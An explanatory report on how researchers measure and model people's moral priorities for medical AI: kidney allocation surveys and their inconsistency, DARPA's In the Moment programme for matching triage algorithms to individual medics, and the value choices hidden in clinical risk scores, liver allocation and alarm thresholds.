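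Individuals varied widely in consistency. Only 5 of the 52 people never reversed themselves on any of the six pairs, while some were only 50% consistent on a contested pair, no better than chance.

People's answers were least stable when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit model to each person's answers and used it to calculate the gap between the two patients in each pair. The smaller the gap on contested pairs, the more often the person switched (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). The number of differences between the patients mattered less, since one of the clear pairs differed on all five features, like the contested pairs. Haste doesn't seem to explain the switching. On the most evenly split pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. They also had to confirm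 every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, because even simulated people who followed one fixed rule produced models that agreed only 89% of the time.

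*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar results. It reports reversal rates of roughly 6% to 20% among 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, with more reversals on pairs that involved more trade-offs. People who considered more features were also less stable. All these participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or kidney patients might give different results.

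### How one answer can change a ranking

A small invented example shows why a reversal rate of one in ten matters. A person answers ten questions. In five of them the patients differ only in whether they have a young child, and the person picks the parent four times. In the other five, one patient would gain ten more years of life than the other, and the person picks that patient four times. With such simple questions, the logit model's weights are the logarithms of the odds:

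- Having a young child: ln(4/1) = 1.39
- Gaining ten more years: ln(4/1) = 1.39, or 0.139 per year

Now two new patients arrive. A has a young child, which adds 1.39 points. B has none but would gain eight more years, which adds 1.11 points, so A ranks first.

Suppose the person had reversed one answer about parents, picking the parent three times out of five. The weight on having a child falls to ln(3/2) = 0.41, and B now ranks first. The predicted chance that this person would choose A drops from 57% to 33%, although none of the ten questions was about A and B.

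A longer survey gives only partial protection. With 60 answers in the same proportions, two reversals against parents would put B first. Random reversals in both directions would tend to cancel out, but a change in how the person thinks about parents would not.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they made such choices. Participants said which features should count and then talked through three pairs, two of them based on contested pairs from the 2024 study.

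Participants often agreed that a feature mattered but disagreed about why. Some treated time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and some as a matter of fairness. Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the figures. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Several gave weight to waiting time only once it reached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis.

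Participants' rules also changed from case to case. Two participants gave weight to a patient's children only if the children or the patient was young. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair of patients than in the second, because the third pair were more alike in other ways. When a choice was hard, some people based it on a single feature and others added up points for each patient.

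Four of the 20 participants changed their minds as they talked. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then started using it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. One participant explained a choice and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Most participants said that assigning weights to features was close to what they were doing, though they couldn't give exact figures. A fixed weighted sum can represent only some of their habits:

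| What people did | Can a fixed weighted sum represent it? |
|---|---|
| Gave some features more weight than others | Yes |
| Treated one dependent and three as the same | Only if researchers recode the feature as yes or no |
| Counted children only when the patient was young | Only with an extra term for that combination |
| Ignored a difference in life-years when it was small | No |
| Changed their view of a feature partway through | No, because the weights stay the same |
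| Felt unable to choose | No; it can show a near tie, but not the reason for it |

Ignoring small differences can make priorities circular. One participant put years of life first, but looked at dependents if the patients were close on years. Suppose "close" means within four years. X would gain 10 years and has two dependents, Y would gain 13 and has one, and Z would gain 16 and has none. This rule puts X ahead of Y and Y ahead of Z, because each pair is close on years and the first patient has more dependents. But it puts Z ahead of X, because they differ by six years. A weighted sum can't reproduce these choices, because it gives each patient a single score, and a ranking by score can't be circular.

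A linear model would therefore treat some of this person's answers as mistakes, even if they applied the rule perfectly every time. But a program shouldn't necessarily copy the rule, because it produces no winner when X, Y and Z are all waiting, and who got the kidney would depend on the arbitrary order in which the patients were compared. The designer would have to ask the person what they want in such cases.

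### Why people reverse themselves

Tiredness, a lapse of attention or a passing mood can change a person's answer without changing their priorities. If reversals are such noise, a designer can repeat the question and use the most common answer, or fit a model that tolerates some errors. The reversals in the 2024 study were slow, which is evidence against simple carelessness. But in the follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, the least consistent group answered faster than others who often reversed themselves, which suggests that noise explains some people's reversals better than others'.

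People may also be working out their priorities as they answer. In the follow-up, the steadier half of participants relied increasingly on their most important feature. A designer should give more weight to their later answers if they were arriving at a considered view, but to their earlier answers if they were getting tired and taking shortcuts. A designer can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

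Someone who is undecided between A and B may pick A on Monday and B on Wednesday without any change in their priorities. Neither answer expresses a preference, and averaging them creates one that the person doesn't hold. The designer needs a separate rule for such cases and must be able to justify it to the patients, who do care about the result.

Finally, answers may vary because the question is flawed. Some interviewed participants wanted more information about the patients, and someone who guesses the missing details differently each time may also answer differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training AI systems on human ratings, goes further and argues that in many domains people have no preference until somebody asks for one. Repeating a flawed question won't help, so the designer has to reword it, supply the missing facts or stop asking it.

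Even a bad question can produce very stable answers. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they could toss a coin instead, most did. If people had been retested on the forced choice, their answers would probably have been very stable, and a designer might have concluded that people want a difference of one drink a week to decide who gets a kidney.

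### Allowing "undecided" as an answer

McElfresh and colleagues gave two groups 15 questions about who should receive a kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose to flip the coin in 275 of 930 answers. On one question, 54 people in the first group chose the same patient. In the second group, only 22 chose that patient and 35 chose the coin.

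Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient doesn't reproduce the answers people gave when they had to choose a patient. Across all 15 questions, the more popular patients received 83% of these forced votes. In the group that could choose a coin flip, they received 77% if flips are split this way and 89% if flips are left out. Evidently, the people who chose the coin would not all have picked at random without it.

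People who can't choose between two patients may find them too similar to separate, think both deserve the kidney, or see each as better in some respects. McElfresh and colleagues modelled these and other reasons mathematically and found that no single model fitted everybody. An "undecided" button therefore works best with a follow-up question, because a coin toss may suit someone who sees no difference between the patients but not someone who wants more information. Designers also can't assume that a program will reproduce people's indecision, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models seldom choose a coin toss when offered one.

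### Using stability and modelling individuals

Another approach is to repeat questions and rely on the stable answers. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tested a version of this with two sets of repeated kidney choices, from 30 and 80 participants. They compared models of each individual, a model of the whole group, and a group model that also received a measure of how consistently people had answered. These are the shares of choices that each predicted correctly using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees:

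| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 91.93% | 89.85% |
| Group | 91.53% | 90.88% |
| Group with stability | 91.74% | 90.92% |

Adding stability improved the group model by 0.21 and 0.04 percentage points, too little to matter in practice. With two other algorithms, it raised accuracy in two comparisons and lowered it in two. Sheraz and colleagues call their results somewhat mixed, but still see theoretical reasons to look for stable preferences.

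These figures don't show what would happen if a designer discarded the unstable answers. Doing so would lose useful information, because people are least stable on close calls, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line. A program trained only on stable answers would learn mostly from easy cases but still have to decide the hard ones.

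Modelling each person separately avoids blending people who use different rules. In six comparisons by Sheraz and colleagues, the individual models beat the plain group model five times, each time by less than two percentage points. But an individual model is limited by how consistently the person decides. In the follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, one type of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. For the least consistent group, errors also rose with time since training in three of four tests.

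Models of individual people can also use more realistic decision rules. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fits models that first edit each feature, for instance by ignoring it or turning a number of dependents into a yes or no, and then compare patients on the edited features. On kidney choices, these models were at least as accurate as earlier ones. Their main advantage is that people can read the rule fitted to their choices and object if it is wrong.

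### Asking for reasons

Asking people why they changed their answers could help distinguish causes that their choices alone don't reveal. Someone who says "I hadn't thought about the children" has learned something, while someone who can't explain the change may just have been tired. Keswani and colleagues, who ran the interviews, suggest adding short discussions to surveys, since interviewing everyone at length would cost too much. What people say about their priorities also needs checking, because in the follow-up study, the participants with the steadiest answers tended to name more features as important than their choices reflected.

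Some evidence also suggests that people's reasons add little to predictions of their choices. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, rather than individual patients. Each participant answered about 40 questions and could explain their answers. The method accepts "equal" as an answer and allows a margin of error, so choosing X over Y rules out only weights that put Y clearly ahead. Language models that received the written explanations predicted people's choices no better than a weighted sum did.

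Thresholds and exceptions may matter less when people compare whole policies than when they compare two patients, so this result doesn't refute the interview findings. The result suggests that a weighted sum can be good enough for some questions, and that asking about policies is one way to find such questions. Even when people's reasons don't improve prediction, a designer may still need them to decide which of two conflicting answers to follow.

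## Measuring how an individual medic decides

The kidney studies tested volunteers with nothing at stake. DARPA's In the Moment programme has set out to measure medics, doctors and nurses one at a time, so that a machine can decide as a particular person would. In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA asked for algorithms that could take on "human-off-the-loop" decisions, meaning that they would choose and act unsupervised.

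DARPA gave two example uses. A small unit with little medical training might carry a program modelled on a group of highly experienced triage experts. A combat support hospital might run one tuned to its commander, a trauma surgeon. The commander would probably have to answer for the program's decisions, and so would want it to decide as they would. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as the willingness to delegate difficult decisions, which does not separate believing in a program from delegating to it.

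DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) traces the method for judging such a machine to medical imaging. Radiologists often draw different outlines around the same organ, so researchers call a program comparable to a human if its outline falls within the spread of the experts' outlines. In the Moment makes the same comparison using decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how a person decides, such as seeking or avoiding risk. A program that falls within the spread resembles the experts, but the experts may be wrong, so the choice of experts matters. DARPA expected to use small pools of perhaps three to five people whom the military already trusted with critical decisions.

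### Teams and phases

DARPA divided the work among seven organisations in 2023. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology (SoarTech) measure how people decide, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithmic decision-makers. CACI runs the evaluations. The call for proposals barred the evaluator from also holding a contract for either the measurement or the building work. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on policy, law and ethics.

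The original plan was for 24 months on triage in small units, matching a machine to a group of experts, and then 18 months on mass-casualty triage, matching it to one person. The second phase began in April 2025 and also covers cyber defence, where the competing aims include keeping data confidential and keeping systems running. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* adds that machines in this phase have to match several attributes at once. DARPA's target for the first phase was that professionals would prefer an aligned machine 60% of the time over a baseline decision-maker, which is the same system with no alignment target set. The target for the second phase is 85%.

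### Choosing the attributes

The list of attributes has changed several times. SoarTech drew up an early version with advice from a former NATO force surgeon. In *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, Phillips, Tanaka and Woods describe five attributes, each scored from 1 to 10: willingness to deny care, willingness to depart from policy, concern for patients' later quality of life, priority for the mission, and readiness to value some lives above others. Ten people, five with no medical training, tried the scenarios. The paper shows synthetic figures that approximate their answers.

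*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same pilot and reports that the participants fell into clusters with distinct styles. But 28 responses from ten people are too few to show that these styles exist among medics in general.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) used a different set of attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. They drew these from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. SoarTech's main experiments then concentrated on lives saved and quality of life. The programme's evaluation team later used four other attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

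| Attribute | A high scorer tends to | A low scorer tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Treat whichever patients will bring the most survivors | Treat the most severely injured, even if fewer people survive |
| Quality of life | Favour patients likely to regain good function | Give priority to patients with severe impairments, even if these will last |
| Merit focus | Give less priority to patients who are to blame for the situation | Disregard blame |
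| Affiliation focus | Favour patients with ties to the medic's own unit | Disregard the patient's unit |
| Personal safety | Protect themselves when triage may be dangerous | Accept more danger to reach patients |
| Search or stay | Leave current patients to look for others | Stay with current patients |

In the three-casualty example, a surgeon with a high score for lives saved would operate on B and C, and one with a low score would operate on A. The low scorer follows a different principle, treating the sickest first, but still cares about saving lives. Putting both principles on one scale treats them as opposites and leaves no clear position for a surgeon who would rather draw lots.

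The choice of attributes also matters. A machine could match a medic perfectly on lives saved and still treat a wounded enemy fighter in a way the medic would find appalling. DARPA had not settled which attributes to use by September 2025, when it wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), "We need to understand what to align to."

### What a probe reveals

A probe is a short scenario with fixed options, written to reveal one attribute. Hu and colleagues give an example that tests continuing care, the tendency to stay with current patients rather than switch to new ones. In it, you are the only emergency medical technician in a rural community, and you have just loaded a gunshot patient into the ambulance. Your partner says another patient, in equally serious condition, is inside the shop. The police say the person in your ambulance is an armed robber and the other patient is the clerk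 he shot. The ambulance can take only one patient.

Driving off with the robber counts as high continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low. Each scenario's writer assigned these labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them.

However, the choice could also reflect a view about merit. A technician might keep the robber on board because moving patients wastes time, or because they refuse to judge who deserves an ambulance. Another might switch because the clerk is innocent, though they would never have unloaded an ordinary patient. Hu and colleagues gave the probe to a language model instructed to value continuing care. It chose to take the robber, and its written explanation cited both continuity and a refusal to judge worthiness.

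A second version of the probe could separate the two attributes by having the clerk already in the ambulance and the robber still in the shop. A technician who cares about continuity will take whoever is on board, which means the robber in the original version and the clerk in the new one. A technician who cares about merit will take the clerk both times.

Another way to isolate an attribute is to set the other considerations against it. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering language models, includes a probe in which a thief is more seriously injured than a bystander who tried to stop the theft. Severity favours treating the thief first, so someone who starts with the bystander must be giving weight to something else, most likely merit.

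### From answers to a profile

SoarTech's probes put participants in the place of a combat medic. In one, they see two casualties and choose among five courses of action. Each answer gets a score on the attribute being measured, and we can put that score on a scale from 0 (low) to 1 (high).

The average is the simplest summary of a medic's answers, but it can mislead. For example, a medic whose four answers score 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has an average of 0.7, which doesn't show that the medic usually leans strongly one way and occasionally goes the other.

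Cohn and colleagues therefore turn the answers into a smooth distribution with a technique called kernel density estimation. It places a small bell-shaped curve over each answer and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)]

Here *n* is the number of answers, x₁ to xₙ are their scores, and K is the bell curve. For this medic, the result has a tall peak near 0.9 and a small one near 0.2. The analyst has to choose how wide to make each curve. Narrow curves produce a row of separate spikes, while very wide ones merge into a single peak. With few answers, the shape of the profile depends heavily on this choice.

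### Comparing two profiles

The machine answers the same kind of probes and gets a profile of its own. An alignment score is a number for how closely the two match, and DARPA suggested a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). Cohn and colleagues compare the profiles using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each one lies from the average of the two. If P is the medic's profile, Q is the machine's, and M is their average, then

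JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where *p*, *q* and *m* are the shares that P, Q and M give to each part of the scale, and Σ means adding up over all the parts. The result is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that don't overlap at all.

An invented example divides the scale into three bins. The medic gives mostly high answers, while the machine gives mostly middling ones.

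| Bin | Medic *p* | Machine *q* | Average *m* | *p* log₂(*p/m*) | *q* log₂(*q/m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.100 | 0.175 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.125 | 0.161 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.351 | −0.200 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.126 | 0.136 |

The divergence is half of 0.126 plus half of 0.136, or 0.131. Subtracting this from 1 gives a simple alignment score of 0.87.

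A high score does not necessarily mean a close match. A machine with the medic's profile reversed (0.6 low, 0.3 middle, 0.1 high) would have a divergence of 0.286 and still score 0.71. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a badly matched machine would get.

The formula also doesn't account for which answer belongs to which probe. A medic might always try to save the most people when there are many casualties, and always treat the sickest first when there are only two. If half of the probes are of each kind, the medic's profile is half high and half low. A machine that did the reverse would have the same profile and a perfect score, yet would disagree with the medic every time. DARPA's call for proposals had already defined alignment as showing the same attributes as the trusted humans "in the same contexts". Comparing overall profiles can't check that condition, so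 evaluators would also need to compare answers probe by probe.

### Squeezed scores and too few probes

SoarTech started using distributions after a simpler approach failed. In a small internal test, the team represented each alignment target (the attribute values a machine is told to match) as a single number. Scores bunched together, typically between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for machines whose decisions the team had written to match the target perfectly. The scores spread out when the team used distributions as targets instead.

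Representing a medic's answers with a single number might cause this. Suppose a medic answers high (1) half the time and low (0) the other half, so the target is 0.5. If the score for each answer is 1 minus its distance from the target, both answers score 0.5. A perfect copy of the medic would then get the same score as a machine that always answers high.

Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario. A trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics used only about 12 for each attribute, which Cohn and colleagues concluded was too few. Alignment scores in that trial did not predict trust.

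If a medic would choose the high option 60% of the time in the long run, a rough calculation puts the typical error in the measured share at about 14 percentage points with 12 probes and about 8 points with 40. Kernel density estimation can turn 12 answers into a smooth curve, but the curve contains no more information about the medic than the answers do.

More probes take more of a busy medic's time. DARPA wanted no more than hundreds of questions in total for each domain. It hoped service members might one day answer them in the field as the last step before accepting a machine.

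The trial also showed that participants often didn't understand the situation well enough to apply their own priorities, so SoarTech added a standard estimate of injury severity, calculated from each patient's visible vital signs. This probably made the probes better measures of values, since medics were less likely to choose differently just because they disagreed about how badly hurt each patient was.

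The next experiment used only six probes per scenario. By the same rough calculation, the typical error for six answers is 20 percentage points, so SoarTech needed to get more information from each answer.

### Calibrated scoring

Under the original method, experts decided in advance how high or low each option was on an attribute. If they misjudged an option, the error went into everyone's profile. Cohn and colleagues later developed a method that uses a reference population to learn what each choice reveals. These people respond to the realistic probes and also complete some simple trade-off tasks, which show where they stand on an attribute. The researchers can then calculate how often people at each level of the attribute choose each option, and use these frequencies to estimate where a new person stands.

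Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simple tasks sort the population into three equal groups, and two probes each offer a choice between treating several patients and treating the sickest one.

| Group on lives saved | Chooses several patients in probe 1 | Chooses several patients in probe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% |
| Middle | 50% | 95% |
| High | 80% | 97% |

If a new medic chooses the several patients in probe 1, the chance that this medic belongs in the high group is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8), or 53%. Making the same choice in probe 2 raises the chance only to 54%, because nearly everyone chooses that option. A scorer using fixed labels would count both answers as equally strong evidence of a high score.

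When the team rescored its latest experiment in this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation better than it had with the original scores. But the team devised the method after seeing where those scores had failed, so it needs testing on new participants. The results also depend on the reference population. If emergency nurses interpret a probe differently from combat medics, a table built from medics' answers will score the nurses inaccurately.

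### Behaviour in virtual reality

Choosing from a list is much easier than triaging casualties at a blast site, so McVay and colleagues tested whether attribute scores matched behaviour in virtual-reality triage, where participants could move around and act freely. The 75 people recruited for the wider evaluation came from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and 52 of them were combat medics.

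McVay and colleagues report that the scores predicted the order in which people treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients, how close they were to others in the scene, and how they responded when a threat appeared. One would expect medics with a high affiliation focus, for instance, to reach members of their own unit sooner, and those who put personal safety first to retreat from the threat.

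This is the programme's best evidence that probes measure something beyond the ability to answer probes. Its strength is hard to judge because the team's slides list the effects without their sizes. An attribute could predict treatment order well enough to rule out chance and still leave most of the differences between medics unexplained.

Virtual reality also adds errors. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, a study of emergency responders, notes that people unused to the controllers may take longer to triage and treat casualties. The simulator also sometimes failed to register a treatment that missed an invisible target on the patient's body. A medic may therefore spend a long time beside one casualty because they prefer to stay or because they are having trouble with a virtual tourniquet.

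### Traits or reactions?

A profile is useful for delegation only if it predicts how the medic will decide later, in situations the probes didn't cover. Cohn and colleagues assume that it does, calling attributes "stable, psychologically grounded traits". In their view, the same underlying value can lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Their example is a medic who prioritises saving the most lives but may turn to the most critical patients once enough others are safe.

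They may be right, since a sensible person does respond to circumstances. But if a stable trait can explain both consistent choices and, by adapting to context, inconsistent ones, then no pattern of answers could count against the assumption. To test it, researchers would have to predict when a medic will switch.

DARPA has been more cautious. In its 2022 call, it wrote that attributes "may change across scenarios". In August 2025, after the programme's first phase had ended, it asked applicants in *SBIR*, a call for further research, to validate the hypothesis that attributes can be identified and measured and are meaningfully linked to people's decisions. It also asked for models that allow for varying degrees of consistency within one person.

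A study from outside the programme directly compares simulated and real triage. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) had 45 emergency doctors in Pennsylvania play an online simulation. The doctors worked at hospitals without trauma centres, where they must decide which injured patients to transfer to one. The researchers obtained records of real patients for 38 of the doctors.

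Their analysis separates two things that affect a transfer decision. Sensitivity is a doctor's ability to tell severe injuries from minor ones. The threshold is how readily the doctor transfers a patient when unsure, and it reflects attitudes such as tolerance of risk, so it is the closer of the two to a decision-maker attribute. Mohan and colleagues calculate it from patients with minor injuries:

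threshold = ln(share kept at the hospital / share transferred)

A higher number means a doctor is more reluctant to transfer patients. In the simulation, doctors transferred 37% of patients with minor injuries, which gives ln(0.63/0.37), or about 0.5. In practice, a typical doctor saw 579 such patients a year and transferred 15, which gives about 3.6.

The doctors were consistent within the simulation. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to similar cases correlate and usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for minor injuries and 0.86 for severe ones. But a doctor's threshold in the simulation was not clearly related to their threshold in practice (correlation 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51). Among doctors who treated at least ten severely injured patients a year, sensitivity in the simulation did correlate with sensitivity in practice, at 0.46.

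These doctors behaved consistently in one setting, but this was not a reliable guide to how they behaved in another, even though almost all of the 12 doctors the researchers interviewed described the simulation as realistic. The simulation left out some of the obstacles to transferring a real patient, and Mohan and colleagues suggest that this may have distorted the thresholds.

The result doesn't prove that thresholds are only reactions to a scenario. The study could easily have missed a modest correlation, because the sample was smaller than planned and each doctor saw at most 13 simulated patients with minor injuries, about the number of probes that SoarTech found insufficient. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate correlation. Transferring a patient is also a different decision from choosing between two casualties, so attributes such as merit focus might carry over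 better.

Retesting the same medics after several weeks, with different scenarios, would be a more direct check. It is worth doing because people's answers were unstable in the kidney studies. Cohn and colleagues list tracking people's profiles over time as future work.

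## Priorities built into scores, thresholds and prediction targets

Many programs that already sort patients are ordinary statistical models. Their priorities come from choices that look technical, made by developers who never profiled a medic or surveyed the public. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a standard equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Its developers judged it by how closely it matched a more laborious measurement, and doctors use cut-offs in the result to decide who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate if the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but major hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force recommended a new equation without it.

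A triage model's developers have to decide which event it predicts, how high the probability must be to raise an alarm, and how to rank patients when there isn't room for all of them, although the model appears to supply only probabilities.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software picks the candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. The product gave every patient a risk score and automatically put forward those in the top 3%.

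The developer had trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year. Cost is a plausible measure of need because sick people cost more and insurers keep good records of spending, but spending also depends on whether people can get care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The program predicted costs well for both groups, so it ranked Black patients too low for how sick they were. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

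The program didn't use race as an input, so deleting it could not have helped. The developer confirmed the problem in its own records of about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%.

A hospital could defend the original target if it wanted the programme to save money, but not if it wanted to help the sickest patients. The software would have passed the same accuracy tests in either case.

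Developers also have to define "illness". *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, a study of models that predict depression, points out that training on clinicians' diagnoses gives the clinicians' interpretation precedence over what patients report. Training on patients' questionnaires instead may change who is referred.

### A five-year limit on the benefit of a liver

The UK scheme for allocating donated livers predicts survival, which is much closer than cost to what patients need. Since March 2018, it has offered most livers from donors with confirmed brain-stem death to named patients in order of their Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind it, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. The score is the difference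 between their predictions:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 characteristics of the recipient, including age, and six of the donor.

The model looks only five years ahead, because the designers lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, argues that this underestimates the benefit for younger people. Someone who would live another 40 years with a new liver gets credit for five at most. Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, combined with some synthetic data, gives these median predictions in days:

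| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups had equally severe liver disease on the standard measures. Both groups' predicted survival after a transplant is close to the five-year maximum (1,826 days), so the score depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without one. The older group's score is nearly twice the younger group's.

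A longer horizon can reverse the order in which patients are ranked. In an invented example, a 35-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without and 12 with. The older patient gains more over five years (4.3 years against 2.6), but the younger patient gains more over a lifetime (27.6 years against 11.3).

The short horizon brings the score closer to counting lives than to counting life-years, a choice US pandemic planners mostly made on purpose, so it isn't simply a mistake. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years across the population. Results since the launch are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10%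 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The proportion has ranged from 6% to 12% since, in a period that includes the pandemic.

A target based on survival also gives no weight to how people live while they wait. In the charities' statement, one patient recalled, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Others could not work, and another had itching that made sleep almost impossible.

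The scheme's statisticians updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, they set to zero the effect of being a hospital inpatient in the models for patients without cancer. A wider review then produced draft recommendations, which include no longer using age as an unadjusted variable, adding quality of life, and giving patients a way to appeal and to calculate their own scores. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, largely welcomes them, but the charity also complains that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. Age remained in the allocation policy that came into force in October 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025), the service's medical director for transplantation reported that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

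Mismatches between stated aims and scores also occur outside Britain. In *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 127 articles on organ allocation in the United States, where federal rules require equity. They found that the scores rely on predictions of death and emphasise model performance.

### Where to set the alarm

Even a perfectly chosen prediction target doesn't determine when staff should act. Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a patient in the waiting room has sepsis, then either alerts a doctor or does not. Let C_FP be the loss from a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the loss from a missed case (a false negative), each measured against the right decision for that patient.

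An alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of silence is *p* × C_FN. The alarm is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the program should raise the alarm whenever *p* is above the threshold

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Flagging patients at exactly 10% risk would produce nine false alarms for every real case, the most that this ratio can justify.

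The threshold matters as much as the model. In a hypothetical department, 700 patients have a 3% risk, 200 have a 15% risk and 100 have a 50% risk.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed cases | Total cost if a miss counts as 9 false alarms | Total cost if a miss counts as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 21 | 409 | 283 |
| 30% | 50 | 51 | 509 | 203 |

The predictions are the same in both rows. People who think a miss is nine times worse should prefer the lower threshold, and people who think it is three times worse should prefer the higher one.

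Anyone who knows a program's threshold t can also calculate how much worse it implies a missed case is than an unnecessary intervention, since that ratio is (1 − t) / t. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* describes a tool that recommended a mental health referral when the risk of postpartum depression exceeded 30%. Patients had trouble understanding why it acted at that point, and one asked, "what about those people in the middle?" The threshold makes sense if missing a case is about 2.3 times worse than an unnecessary referral, which is a judgment patients can dispute much more easily than the 30% figure.

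The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If 20% of the patients whom a program rates at 10% actually have sepsis, an alarm set at 10% treats a miss as only four times worse than a false alarm, whatever the hospital intended. The formula also assumes that the harm from each kind of error is fixed, but a false alarm in a crowded department takes a doctor away from someone else. If crowding tripled the harm from a false alarm, a miss would be three times worse than a false alarm instead of nine, and the threshold would have to rise to 25%, which can't happen in a program with a fixed threshold.

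The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. A false alarm uses the hospital's staff time, while the patient bears most of the harm from a miss, so a hospital that counts only its own losses will set the alarm threshold too high for its patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking who bears the consequences of each kind of error before trusting a tool.

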